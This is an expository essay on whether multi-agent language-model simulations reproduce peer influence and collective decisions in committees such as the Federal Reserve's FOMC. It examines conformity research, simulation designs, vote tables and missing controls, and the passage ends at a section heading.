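# Can language models reproduce peer influence and collective decisions in human committees?

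## Committees, peer influence and language-model agents

Committees make many decisions that one person could make alone, such as setting a central bank's interest rate or reaching a jury's verdict. The members look at much the same evidence, listen to one another and vote, and some of them change their minds along the way. Researchers now imitate such groups with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They run several copies of a model, assign each copy the views of one member, show all of them the same documents, pass messages between them and collect their votes. Whether the simulated committee reaches the same decision as the real one is a separate question from whether its members influence one another as people do, but it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

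*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), whose twelve voting members set the US policy interest rate. The simulation used seven agents, each an instance of a language model prompted to act as one member. Each agent's prompt included a persona, the text that told it whom it represented. Two personas were hawkish (for higher rates), two were dovish (for lower rates) and three were neutral. Every agent received the same summary of regional business conditions, recent inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two rate decisions. It then voted by generating the word "raise", "hold" or "lower", with a short justification. In the next round, each agent received the whole group's votes, justifications and stances, and voted again. The rounds stopped when all seven agreed.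 If they still disagreed after ten rounds, the most popular answer won. Across 60 past meetings, 234 of the 420 individual votes were to hold before the exchange, and 296 were after it.

The design does not reveal what moved those votes. Each agent received its peers' votes, reasons and stances together, so the effects of a good argument, a large majority and a respected source cannot be separated. Some agents would probably have switched if asked again with nothing new in the prompt, because the researchers set the model to produce varied output. That randomness alone is unlikely to have moved the total so far in one direction.

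Takano and colleagues treat an agent's vote as a draw from a probability distribution, P(z | x, v, Z, φ), where z is the vote, x the text the agent reads, v the economic figures, Z the group's output in the previous round and φ the agent's persona. In this notation, peer influence means that the distribution changes when Z changes and x, v and φ stay the same.

### Language models and their training

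A language model assigns probabilities to what could come next in a text. Developers build one in two main stages, pre-training and post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as learning to predict how a document continues from its beginning, using books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations. The resulting base model can imitate many kinds of speaker, because predicting the next post in a forum argument requires some representation of who is arguing and how each of them writes. In post-training, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the replies they judge helpful and accurate. Chat models have gone through both stages.

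The word "pre-trained" causes some confusion in this literature because it usually means that the researchers used a finished chat model without tuning it further. Takano and colleagues, for example, describe their agents as pre-trained models, but they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model from July 2024 that had also been through post-training. In the strict sense, the word describes a base model, which has had no post-training. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use the strict sense in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, and observe that most work on simulating people instead prompts chat models with persona descriptions.

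The distinction matters for committees because post-training aims at one consistent, helpful voice, while simulating a committee takes several voices that disagree. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on records of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. The base models predicted people's responses better in almost every pairing. The average difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation for models tuned to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of the Qwen model family, so the problem does not seem to be going away in newer chat models. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, instruction-tuned models did better on questions where people mostly agreed. Base models came closer to the human answers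 on questions that divided people, and questions that need a committee tend to be of this kind.

### Why people move towards a group

The standard account of group pressure comes from Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence is influence to accept what another person reports "as evidence about reality". If five colleagues read a chart differently from you, they may have noticed something you missed. Normative influence is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another". You go along because the others would like you to, or because disagreeing is unpleasant. The two usually occur together, but a person can say things he does not believe in order to fit in, or accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to please him.

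To separate the two kinds of influence, Deutsch and Gerard modified Solomon Asch's line experiment with 101 students. Each student had to say which of three lines matched a given line, an easy task, but on 12 of every 18 trials the other participants first unanimously gave a wrong answer. Each student completed two series of 18 trials. Face to face with three accomplices, students made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group. In another version, they sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. The average fell to 5.92 errors. That is still far more than people make when they judge alone (Asch's control group averaged well under one), and Deutsch and Gerard attributed the remaining errors mainly to informational influence.

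The experimenters then kept the partitions and the lights but offered theatre tickets to the five groups, out of twenty, with the fewest errors. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, errors more than doubled, to 12.47. The lines and the other answers had not changed, and seven of the fifteen students in this condition mentioned unprompted that they had felt an obligation to the others. The split between the two kinds of influence is rough, because each condition had only 13 to 15 students and many of those behind the partitions did not grasp that nobody could identify their answers. But the effect of the prize is hard to explain except by the students' sense of belonging to a team.

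Students who committed more firmly to their own answers were influenced less by the group. Behind the partitions, those who first wrote their answer on an erasable pad made an average of 3.90 errors, while those who wrote it on a sheet they signed and handed in made 1.38. In their simulation, Takano and colleagues collect a vote from each agent before the exchange and show the agent that vote again afterwards. A similar procedure would by itself make people less likely to change their minds.

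The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* explains that informational influence normally changes what a person privately thinks. But someone who only wants to fit in may vote with the group without changing their mind. A secret ballot after the meeting can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of influence when the public vote does not.

It is not obvious what normative influence would be in a language-model agent. Deutsch and Gerard noted that a person can be swayed by a measuring instrument that contradicts his eyes, and that this is informational influence with hardly any social element. With agents, the machine is the one being influenced. The prompt in the Takano simulation introduces the peers as "several other models", and the agent has no reputation among them and no future meeting with them. It may still produce accommodating replies, either because its training text contains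 many that people wrote in such situations or because post-training rewards agreeable ones. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conform most on the tasks that are hardest for them, which fits the informational account. This does not rule out normative influence, because Deutsch and Gerard expected uncertainty to make people more open to both.

### Herding, conformity, deference and independent agreement

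Informational and normative influence are reasons for moving. It is a separate matter what a member responds to, and a thought experiment helps here.

Seven people must choose between raising an interest rate and holding it. Before the meeting, each writes a one-page argument and everyone reads all seven. The pages stay the same throughout. One member, Ruth, leans towards holding.

- **The order of speaking.** On the morning of the meeting Ruth receives a survey of firms in her district that nobody else has seen, and it favours a hold. If she votes first, she votes to hold. If she votes fourth, after three colleagues have voted to raise, she votes to raise, on the thought that they may have had private news too. This is herding: she follows earlier choices in place of her own information, and the survey never reaches anyone else. Once every later member would rationally do the same whatever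 their own information, the sequence has become an information cascade.
- **The number of people agreeing.** Now there is no survey, and the members show hands all at once in a trial vote before the real one. When two of the other six favour a raise, Ruth stays with holding. When five do, she switches, although she has heard no argument that she had not already read. This is conformity.
- **The rank of the speaker.** The trial vote splits the other six evenly, and the only thing that changes is the name on the best page in favour of a raise. Under the newest member's name it leaves Ruth where she was. Under the chair's name it moves her. This is deference.

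Ruth could have either kind of motive in each case. She may follow the chair because chairs tend to know more, or because she wants a good committee assignment next year.

A fourth possibility is that the members agree without influencing each other. If the seven were in separate rooms with the same economic data and no knowledge of each other's votes, all of them might still vote to raise because the data support it and they interpret the data alike. The record would show full consensus. People with different training and different districts would need fairly clear evidence to agree this way, but seven agents that are copies of one model may need much less.

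In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the starting answers of real people who had discussed a logic puzzle in 100 small groups, and ran each simulated group with and without sight of the other agents' messages. With the model in its ordinary chat mode, 31% of groups ended in full consensus when the messages were hidden and 87% when they were visible. In a reasoning mode, where the same model works through a problem at length before answering, the figures were 91% and 100%. The exchange of messages therefore accounts for most of the agreement in chat mode but very little of it in reasoning mode, at least on a puzzle that the model could solve alone. The runs with visible messages would not reveal this difference by themselves, because their consensus rates are rather similar in the two modes.

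The natural baseline for any claim about peer influence is a run in which the model can't see its peers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) applies the same idea by measuring herding as the distance between what models choose when they see others' recommendations and what they choose independently.

In real committees, researchers can rarely separate the effects of speaking order, the number of votes already heard and rank. Someone who speaks late has also heard more votes, and in many bodies order follows rank. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) have the junior members of their simulated Federal Reserve committee speak first to limit anchoring on senior voices. With language-model agents, an experimenter can easily change one factor at a time. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making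 in LLM Collectives* (2026), for example, varies the number of misleading peers and their apparent intelligence separately, and finds that increasing either lowers the accuracy of the agent that has to decide.

### Four levels of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches people, and the word means little until one says at which level. Four are useful.

At the *decision* level, researchers compare the agent group's choice on a given case with the human group's choice. The *spread of outcomes* is how often, across many groups, the members are unanimous, split or settle on something false. The level of *individual revisions* covers who changed their mind, and from what to what. The level of *causes* covers what made them change. In practice, this means testing whether agents and people respond alike when a researcher changes the order of speaking, the size of the majority or the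 name of the chair.

A simulation can match a human committee's decision without matching how individual members revise their positions. In a hypothetical example, a human committee of five and its simulated version start from the same positions.

| Member | Before discussion | Human committee, after | Simulated committee, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | raise | raise | hold |
| Ben | raise | raise | raise |
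| Chen | hold | raise | raise |
| Dora | hold | hold | raise |
| Emil | hold | hold | hold |

Both committees vote three to two for a raise, so they match on the decision and the margin. But only one person changed sides in the human committee, while three agents did in the simulated one, including one that left the winning side. The simulation would therefore satisfy someone forecasting the decision but mislead someone studying persuasion.

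Now suppose that the simulation had moved only Chen. Its revisions would then match the human committee's as well. But nobody could tell from the votes that Chen the person moved because Ana's argument was good, while the agent moved because its prompt named Ana as chair. If both were run again with Emil as chair, the person would still come round to Ana's view, while the agent would stay with Emil.

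In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) found failures of this kind when they repeated a large human experiment with agents in place of people. The participants played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In this game, each player is tempted to exploit the others, though all do better if all cooperate. The agents reproduced the overall course of the human game, in which cooperation fell early and then levelled off. The researchers had chosen this model out of nine for its closeness to the human totals, which makes the match less impressive. Individual agents were much more alike than individual people. When the players sat on a regular grid, the standard deviation of cooperation rates was 0.069 among agents and 0.170 among people. The agents also followed a different rule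 from people when adjusting to their neighbours' previous moves. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random improved parts of the fit but did not remove the difference in rules.

Causes are the hardest level to test. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, explain why a simulation can succeed at the other levels without reproducing the real causes. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, who notes that two sticks with logarithmic scales will give the right products, but most people do not multiply that way. Similarly, a simulation that generates a pattern shows one way the pattern could arise, but there may be many others, some of which may have little to do with what the agents tell each other. *Bias Cascade* (2026) cites earlier work in which the scheduling of agents and the information they are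 exposed to can shape a collective outcome more than their communication does. Transcripts are weak evidence that communication caused an outcome, since language models are best at producing fluent dialogue. Even so, Zhao and colleagues cite a review in which 22 of 35 papers on simulations of this type relied mainly on whether the output seemed believable.

### Who wants simulated committees

The people who build these simulations want different things from them, and the level of fidelity they need differs accordingly.

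Forecasting is the least demanding use of a simulated committee, because the simulation only has to predict the decision, whether or not it reproduces how members reach it. Investors and economists who want to know the next interest-rate decision can check the forecast against the announcement. The agents may not even need to influence one another. Kazinnik and Sinclair found that a formula combining their agents' initial opinions, with no discussion, forecast the Federal Reserve's decisions about as well as the full simulated meeting.

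Testing changes to a committee's rules or membership requires the most from a simulation. A central bank might ask what would happen if the chair lost the power to set the agenda, or if four seats went to people with other views. In slides for a European Central Bank conference, Kazinnik and Sinclair offer their simulated committee for such questions as a tool for modelling how policy gets made, "not as replacements for policymakers", and caution that the results remain somewhat sensitive to the prompts and the choice of model. Many such questions have no historical record to compare with, so the quality of the answer depends on the causes built into the simulation. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model which merely reproduces a pattern cannot support such an answer at all. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) also warns that small choices, such as the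 wording of a persona or the way an agent's memory is cut short, can dominate a comparison between two policies without being noticed.

Some psychologists and social scientists want agents to stand in for human subjects, who are slow to recruit and expensive. Agents can help estimate how often juries deadlock if they produce the right spread of outcomes, but a study of who gives way to whom requires each agent to change its position when the person it represents would. Early signs for this second use are discouraging. When Binz and colleagues added facts about each participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and questionnaire scores, the models' predictions of that participant's responses hardly improved. This result does not carry over directly to committee simulations, where personas can be much richer and include speeches and biographies of well-known officials. Still, it means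 researchers cannot assume that an agent will behave like a particular person just because its prompt describes that person.

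## How a simulated committee is built

A simulated committee is a program that sends prompts to a language model and stores the replies. The researchers decide what information each agent gets, when it gets the others' views, and what counts as the group's decision. Any of these choices can make the agents look more or less open to influence than they are.

Many of the conventions for building simulated committees come from multi-agent debate, in which several agents exchange answers to a question to try to do better than one model alone. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of this technique in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*. In about four-fifths of the designs all the agents ran on the same model, in almost three-quarters every agent could see every other agent, and in 86% they received each other's messages word for word. The reviewers attributed this uniformity to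 convention, since few studies had compared the alternatives. These conventions affect only cost and accuracy when agents solve a maths problem, but in a committee simulation they are also assumptions about people, who seldom read a full record of their colleagues' reasoning before each vote.

Takano and colleagues build their simulation of the FOMC in much the same way. They also print their prompts in full, so a reader can compare each part of the design with the conclusions they draw from it.

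### Personas and evidence

This simulation has seven agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini: a strong hawk, a moderate hawk, three neutrals, a moderate dove and a strong dove. Each persona is one sentence long. The strong hawk, for example, "prioritizes controlling inflation and supports aggressive interest rate hikes". None of the agents has a name, a home region or a career. Only the persona sentence distinguishes them, which makes the effect of a stance easy to study. The three neutral agents start from identical prompts, so any difference between their first votes is due to chance.

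Other researchers build more detailed personas. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) sorts past FOMC participants into three types by features such as hawkishness, regional affiliation and years served, and creates one agent for each type. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early FOMC simulation, gives its agents the names, careers and personalities of real officials.

Detail of this kind can give the model the answer. Seok and colleagues print the persona they wrote for Jerome Powell, then the chair, at the May 2018 meeting. It ends by saying he favors keeping interest rates unchanged, which is what the real committee did that month. If this agent votes to hold rates, it may only be repeating its prompt.

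A researcher with records of a real discussion can start each agent from a participant's own answer instead of a description, as Shao did with the logic puzzle. Without that step, the agents would have begun with far better answers than the people did, and any improvement in the group might only have reflected the model's skill. But an agent that starts with a person's answer may still respond to its peers differently than that person did.

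Once an agent has a persona, it receives an evidence packet. In the Takano simulation, the packet's text on business conditions comes from the Beige Book, a report that the Federal Reserve publishes two weeks before each meeting. Every agent received the whole packet, so none had private information, which rules out herding in the strict sense. In the real FOMC, by contrast, the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks bring knowledge of their own districts.

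The packet also determines how much a discussion can add. Seok and colleagues gave their agents a confidential staff analysis that the Federal Reserve releases after five years, but withheld a companion document because it lists the options actually put to the committee. Hou and colleagues included the probabilities that financial markets assigned to each outcome shortly before the meeting. An agent can forecast well by repeating those probabilities, and several agents that do so will agree without influencing each other.

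### First votes and messages

In the opening round, each agent votes without seeing the others. This first private vote is essential to any study of influence, because without it nobody can tell which agents later moved. From the next round on, the prompt opens with the list of the group's votes, justifications and stances, followed by the agent's own stance, its own last vote and the whole evidence packet again. Takano and colleagues write the new vote as

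> zᵢ(t) ~ P(z | x, v, Z(t−1), φᵢ)

Here ~ means "is drawn from", i is the agent and t is the round. As before, x and v are the evidence, Z is the group's output and φ is the persona.

A researcher could separate the effects of the peers' votes, justifications and stances by replaying the same meetings with only the votes in the list, then adding the justifications, then the stances. The list as printed includes every model, so each agent reads its own previous vote twice, once among those of the "other models" and once under its own heading.

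All seven agents vote at the same time in each round, so no agent speaks first. Motger and colleagues found this arrangement in 47% of designs, while in 42% the agents speak one after another. When they take turns, early speakers can anchor the rest, yet few of the studies controlled the order. Seok and colleagues randomize the order. Kazinnik and Sinclair instead have their agents discuss the economy for a full round before any of them names a rate.

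### Stopping and counting

Stopping at the first unanimous vote, with a limit of ten rounds, can produce agreement without any influence. If seven agents ignore each other and each votes in every round to hold with a probability of 80% and to raise with a probability of 20%, all seven will vote to hold in about 21% of rounds (0.8⁷). Within ten rounds, about nine groups in ten will reach such a vote and stop. Across all groups, hold votes would make up 80% of the first ballot but about 98% of the last, and an observer might well conclude that the agents had persuaded one another. Running a fixed number of rounds avoids this problem.

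Takano and colleagues do not report how often their agents became unanimous, but their final vote counts give an upper limit. The moderate dove ended on a raise in only 3 meetings, the strong hawk ended on a hold in 29, and the moderate hawk never ended on a cut, so at most 32 of the 60 meetings can have ended unanimously. In at least 28, some agent still disagreed when the rounds ran out.

In those meetings the option with the most votes won, but real committees often use a different voting rule. FOMC members vote for or against a proposal, and Kazinnik and Sinclair copy this by having the chair propose a single rate after the discussion. When members choose among three options, a minority that wants to raise rates can win because the others split between holding and cutting. This cannot happen when everyone votes yes or no on one rate.

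In Seok and colleagues' simulation of the FOMC, an economist agent drafts three options, and five agents playing officials form confidential views and present them. Each official then speaks three more times, a legal expert comments on the options, and the officials vote. Hours of discussion in the real FOMC usually end in a unanimous vote, but the researchers judged this too difficult for the language models of the time to reproduce, so they let each agent vote for the option it preferred. The simulated committee's decision matched the real one in six of the eight meetings of 2018, while always answering "hold" would have matched four. Apart from one official who voted only once, the agents matched the votes of the officials they played in between 37.5% and 87.5% of meetings.

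The same researchers suspected that the training data for their model, GPT-4o-mini, included information about these meetings, because the model could describe the demand for cars around Cleveland in the late summer of 2018. They therefore instructed it to forget the meeting before each run, and its answers about Cleveland became mostly wrong. But a prompt does not delete anything from a trained model. The instruction may have changed only the answers about Cleveland, in which case information about the real decisions could still have affected the votes.

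### A formula for changing one's mind

Takano and colleagues also propose a theory of how an agent gets from one vote to the next. They assume that it has a hidden stance, θ, with a few possible values such as strongly hawkish or moderately dovish. The probability of a vote is then

> P(zᵢ(t+1) | x, v, Z(t), φᵢ) = Σ P(zᵢ(t+1) | θ, φᵢ) × P(θ | x, v, Z(t), φᵢ)

where the sum runs over all values of θ. For each possible stance, one takes the chance that an agent with that stance would cast this vote, multiplies it by the chance that the agent has that stance now, and adds up the results. The chance of having a given stance follows from Bayes' rule:

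> P(θ | x, v, Z(t), φᵢ) ∝ P(θ | φᵢ) × P(x, v | θ, φᵢ) × ∏ P(zⱼ(t) | θ, φᵢ)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏ multiplies together one term for each agent j. The agent starts from its prior leaning, P(θ | φᵢ), then adjusts it for how well each stance fits the evidence and each of the seven votes.

The term P(zᵢ(t+1) | θ, φᵢ) omits both the evidence and the peers, so they can affect a member's vote only by changing her stance. If unemployment doubles between two meetings, then under the formula a member who remains a strong hawk is no more likely to vote for a cut than she was before. But real hawks vote for cuts in recessions and are still hawks afterwards, because a stance is largely a view about how to respond to evidence.

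The prompts do not fit the formula either. In every round, the program puts the agent's original stance back into the prompt under the heading "Belief". If θ is that stance, it never changes, and neither the data nor the peers should have any effect. The formula could still hold if the persona is the agent's starting point and θ is an internal state that moves away from it during the meeting. This reading is coherent and fits the researchers' list of symbols, where φ stands for the persona text. But nobody measured that internal state, so the experiment cannot show whether the votes depend on it.

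Part of the trouble is that the formula was designed for agents answering factual questions. It comes from *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024), where θ is the concept behind a question, such as the film scene that a trivia question refers to. It makes sense to ask how probable a question is given the concept that produced it. In the FOMC version, the same term becomes the probability of the latest inflation figures given that the agent is a hawk, although inflation does not depend on the agent's leanings.

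### Counting the same evidence seven times

Multiplying the votes together is correct only if each one brings separate evidence. In this simulation all of them come from the same packet.

Suppose a Beige Book passage about rising prices is twice as likely to appear when a raise is the right decision as when a hold is. A reader who starts with even odds should end at 2 to 1 in favour of a raise, a probability of 67%. Now suppose seven agents read the passage and all vote to raise because of it. Their votes add no information beyond the passage. But if an agent treats each vote as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, it multiplies seven 2s together and gets odds of 128 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. The formula also counts the passage itself, through the term for x and v, which would bring the odds to 256 to 1.

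If seven regional officials had each surveyed the firms in their own district, and each survey independently favoured a raise by 2 to 1, odds of 128 to 1 would be right. The votes would look the same in both cases, so a member must know where the evidence came from to judge how much to learn from them. The formula does not include that information.

Estornell and Liu prove that if all the agents are copies of one model, the chance that another round of discussion changes their leading interpretation shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If enough responses share an interpretation, they outweigh both the other responses and the question itself. As one remedy, Estornell and Liu propose passing on only the responses that differ most from each other.

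Actual models may not multiply votes in this way. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted wrong answers into the prompts of small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) after the models had answered correctly. In a test on two of the models, a wrong answer from one named speaker overturned 51.3% of the correct answers, and the same answer from six named speakers overturned 62.7%, a much smaller increase than multiplication would suggest. But one unattributed line repeated six times overturned 74.7%. The models did not discount the repetition as a careful reader would, and Hu and Qu warn against reading the number of agreeing sources as a number of independent judgements.

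### Predicting a decision and making one

Takano and colleagues ask each agent to "predict whether the central bank will Raise, Hold, or Lower" the rate two weeks later, not what it would decide as a member of the FOMC. The answers can differ, since a hawk can want a raise and still expect a hold. Before the discussion, the strong dove voted for a raise in 15 of the 60 meetings and for a cut in only 13. Those votes are reasonable as forecasts but would be strange as the policy choices of a member whose persona "actively supports interest rate cuts".

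The difference affects what agreement means. Forecasters who have the same data but expect different outcomes know that some of them must be wrong, so each has a good reason to move towards the rest. Committee members may disagree because some care more about inflation and others about jobs, and learning that six colleagues want a hold does not remove that disagreement. A member who votes against the majority may also have predicted the outcome correctly. So when these agents converge on a hold, they may only be revising a forecast, and it would be a mistake to count this as members giving way.

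### What the discussion changed

Of the 60 test meetings, 15 ended in a raise, 30 in a hold and 15 in a cut. Takano and colleagues chose meetings around turning points in policy, because long runs of identical decisions would have been too easy to predict. They calculated an F1 score for each outcome and averaged the three. F1 combines precision (the share of predictions of an outcome that were correct) and recall (the share of its actual occurrences that the simulation predicted).

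The full simulation reached an F1 of 0.476, compared with 0.415 for a majority vote on the agents' first answers, before any discussion. The full simulation was right in 31 of 60 meetings (7 raises, 20 holds and 4 cuts). Always answering "hold" would have been right in 30, but its F1 would have been only 0.222 because it never predicts a raise or a cut. The agents therefore had some ability to recognise when the rate would move. They also never predicted a raise when the Federal Reserve cut, or a cut when it raised.

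Discussion raised average recall only from 0.422 to 0.467, equivalent to correctly predicting two more rate changes or four more holds. The vote totals come from a single run of each meeting, and another run might easily have differed by that much. Removing the Beige Book lowered F1 to 0.385, below the 0.415 for agents with personas but no discussion, so the agents' accuracy depended more on what they read about the economy than on what they read from one another. Seven agents with neither personas nor discussion scored 0.399, so personas alone added very little.

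Some theoretical results suggest that discussion helps little. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that update their beliefs based on the answers they see, and proves that under certain conditions an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next. Discussion corrects some agents and misleads others, and on average these effects cancel out. Most of the gain over a single agent then comes from the majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this result with another proof that, under different assumptions, discussion can beat the initial vote. The first result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of its neighbours. A committee of hawks and doves will often violate that condition, so the theory does not settle whether discussion should have helped here.

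Hold votes rose from 234 before the debate to 296 after it, although Takano and colleagues conclude that the debate rounds lessen the agents' strong bias towards Hold. The confusion may come from their table tracking individual votes. Its rows are labelled "after debate" but add up to 135, 234 and 51, the totals from before the debate, while its columns are labelled "before debate" but add up to the totals from after it. With the labels exchanged, the table reads as follows.

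| Vote before discussion | Raise after | Hold after | Lower after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 80 | 55 | 0 | 135 |
| Hold | 16 | 217 | 1 | 234 |
| Lower | 0 | 24 | 27 | 51 |
| Total after | 96 | 296 | 28 | 420 |

The final vote differed from the first in 96 of 420 cases, or 23%. Of these changes, 79 were to Hold and 17 were away from it. This happened even though every prompt included a reminder that holding is not always the best approach. The personas did reduce the Hold votes. Agents cast 280 votes to hold in the run without personas or discussion, compared with 234 when they had personas but had not yet seen each other's answers.

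The changes also differed by stance.

| Agents | Raise, before → after | Hold, before → after | Lower, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hawks | 60 → 58 | 49 → 61 | 11 → 1 |
| Three neutrals | 45 → 31 | 117 → 136 | 18 → 13 |
| Two doves | 30 → 7 | 68 → 99 | 22 → 14 |

The hawks kept almost all of their votes to raise and gave up their votes to cut. If the agents had simply moved towards the majority, the hawks should have given up many of their votes to raise. The doves lost most of their votes to raise and a smaller share of their votes to cut. Much of the movement therefore came from agents dropping votes that did not suit their persona. One possible explanation is that the later prompts list all seven stances side by side, which may lead the model to play each role more strictly. That would be an effect of the peer list, but not persuasion.

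### Asking again with the peers hidden

Some of the 96 changes are probably random, because Takano and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1. Hou and colleagues provide a rough idea of how often an agent votes differently when it receives the same prompt twice. They simulated each of 16 meetings five times with GPT-4o, and between 7% and 13% of votes, depending on the version of their system, differed from the agent's most common vote for that meeting. Two single runs would disagree somewhat more often than that, because either run can contain the unusual vote. This variation is not negligible compared with the 23% of votes that changed in the Takano simulation, although the two studies used different models and designs.

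Fifty-five votes moved from Raise to Hold and 16 moved the other way, while 24 moved from Lower to Hold and only 1 moved back. If each agent had merely drawn a second vote from the same distribution, about as many votes would have moved in each direction. Randomness alone therefore does not explain the imbalance, but it could explain part of it when combined with a rule that stops at the first unanimous vote, since the agents are most likely to coincide on Hold.

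Asking a model a second time can also change its answers systematically. Hu and Qu removed randomness by having their models always give the most probable answer, then asked them to double-check. The models abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers. When Hu and Qu instead inserted six reminders that favoured no answer, such as a request to review the question carefully, the loss rose to 19.7%. Repeating a wrong answer without naming a speaker raised it to 66.5%. The wrong answer clearly had a large effect of its own, but counting every change as influence would have overstated that effect.

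The Takano simulation lacks a control run in which the agents vote again with their peers hidden. The prompt would keep the evidence, the persona, the agent's own last vote and the request for a new one. Only the list of other agents would be removed, and neutral text of about the same length could replace it. Both versions should run for the same fixed number of rounds, and several times for each meeting. If Hold votes rose from 234 to 270 with the peers hidden and to 296 with them visible, the peers would account for 26 of the 62 additional Hold votes, and repeated voting for the other 36. Shao's runs with hidden messages are a control of this kind.

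A language model is well suited to such controls because, unlike a person, it can answer the same question many times with no memory of having done so. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares distributions of answers. The researchers run a model repeatedly, both on its own and with other participants' answers in the prompt, and measure how the frequencies differ. This shows whether the group made the model favour an answer it already gave sometimes or give one it never gave alone.

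In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) avoids sampling. He has a model state its confidence in a claim as a two-digit number and calculates the average from the probabilities the model assigns to each digit. Repeating the measurement gives the same value to within 0.005. He also includes a control turn with no peer message, which separates a model's own drift from its response to others. Small shifts can accumulate over a long discussion. If every exchange raises the group's average confidence by two percentage points, ten exchanges raise it by twenty, whatever the agents believed at the start. Dhayalkar ran simulations of 10,000 agents based on responses measured in eight small open models. For four of the models, this kind of drift led the simulated population to agree confidently on false claims.

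## What matching the Federal Reserve's decisions shows

The seven agents in the Takano simulation correctly predicted the decisions at about half of their test meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair report a much closer match. In the July 2026 version of *FOMC In Silico*, twelve agents stand in for the twelve voting members of the FOMC. Over 218 meetings, the rate they chose differed from the real one by an average of 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The Federal Reserve usually moves its rate by 25 basis points at a time. Most of the evidence against the idea that the agents deliberate as the real members do comes from the same paper.

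### From personas to a vote

Each agent runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, and has a persona based on a committee member's biography, policy leanings and recent speeches. A language model labels the speeches as hawkish, dovish or data-dependent, and the newest count most, so the persona can change as the member's views do. The persona for Kevin Warsh, who became chair in 2026, describes an inflation hawk who thinks current conditions warrant rate cuts. The agents also receive a table of economic figures, the committee's last statement, a news summary and an imitation Beige Book, which a program compiles from the official one and web searches.

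Each agent uses this material to privately recommend a rate, give its reasons and state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The meeting then has five steps.

1. The chair names the main tension in the decision, such as stubborn inflation against a weakening job market, without naming a rate.
2. The members speak in turn about the economy, again without naming a rate. Listeners update their beliefs after each statement.
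3. The chair sums up, and each member states the rate it now favours.
4. The chair proposes a single rate. The members signal support, discomfort or an intention to dissent, and the chair may revise the proposal.
5. The members vote. If fewer than half dissent, the proposal becomes policy. If a majority dissents, the outcome is the median of the members' preferred rates, meaning the middle value when they are put in order.

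In runs for the April 2026 meeting, the private recommendations ranged from 3.38% to 3.88%. The actual rate was 3.625%, the midpoint of the Federal Reserve's target range.

### How far an argument moves a member

The program stores each agent's belief as a bell curve. Its centre, μ, is the rate the agent favours, and its spread, σ, reflects how unsure the agent is. The spread comes from the stated confidence, c, written as a fraction:

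> σ = 25 basis points × (1 − c) / c

An agent with 50% confidence has a spread of 25 basis points, and one with 83% confidence has a spread of about 5. The prompt gives agents these two values as examples of "uncertain" and "very confident".

When a member hears an argument, the program treats it as a noisy measurement of the right rate. If the argument points to a rate s and has a spread of σₛ, the listener's belief becomes

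> new μ = μ + w × (s − μ), where w = σ² / (σ² + σₛ²)

Suppose two members, one unsure and one confident, both favour 3.50% and hear a colleague argue for 4.00%. Kazinnik and Sinclair do not give a value for σₛ, so this example assumes 25 basis points. The unsure member has a spread of 25 basis points, so w is 625/1,250, or one half, and she moves to 3.75%. The confident member has a spread of 5 basis points, so w is 25/650, or about 4%, and he moves to 3.52%. Each also becomes more certain, so a second identical argument moves them less, to 3.83% and 3.54%. If all eleven colleagues argued for 4.00%, the unsure member would end at 3.96% and the confident one at 3.65%.

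Like the formula in the Takano simulation, this rule counts every argument as separate evidence. It also makes the members almost equally hard to persuade. In the April runs, their average confidence was between 80.5% and 85%, which corresponds to spreads of about 4 to 6 basis points.

In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation, a language model writes the arguments, but a formula determines how far a given argument moves a given listener. Their claim that the degree of persuasion is a result of the simulation, because members "are moved by the arguments they hear, not nudged toward a preset target", is therefore only partly right. The October 2025 version also included a preset target. Before the formal meeting, when no one had yet made an argument, the program could pull every belief towards a blend of the committee's mean and median. An agent with a spread of 25 basis points moved about 9%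 of the way in each round. The July version omits this step from its account of the meeting, though its printed prompt still includes an instruction to reflect any "pre-meeting consensus building".

### The backtest

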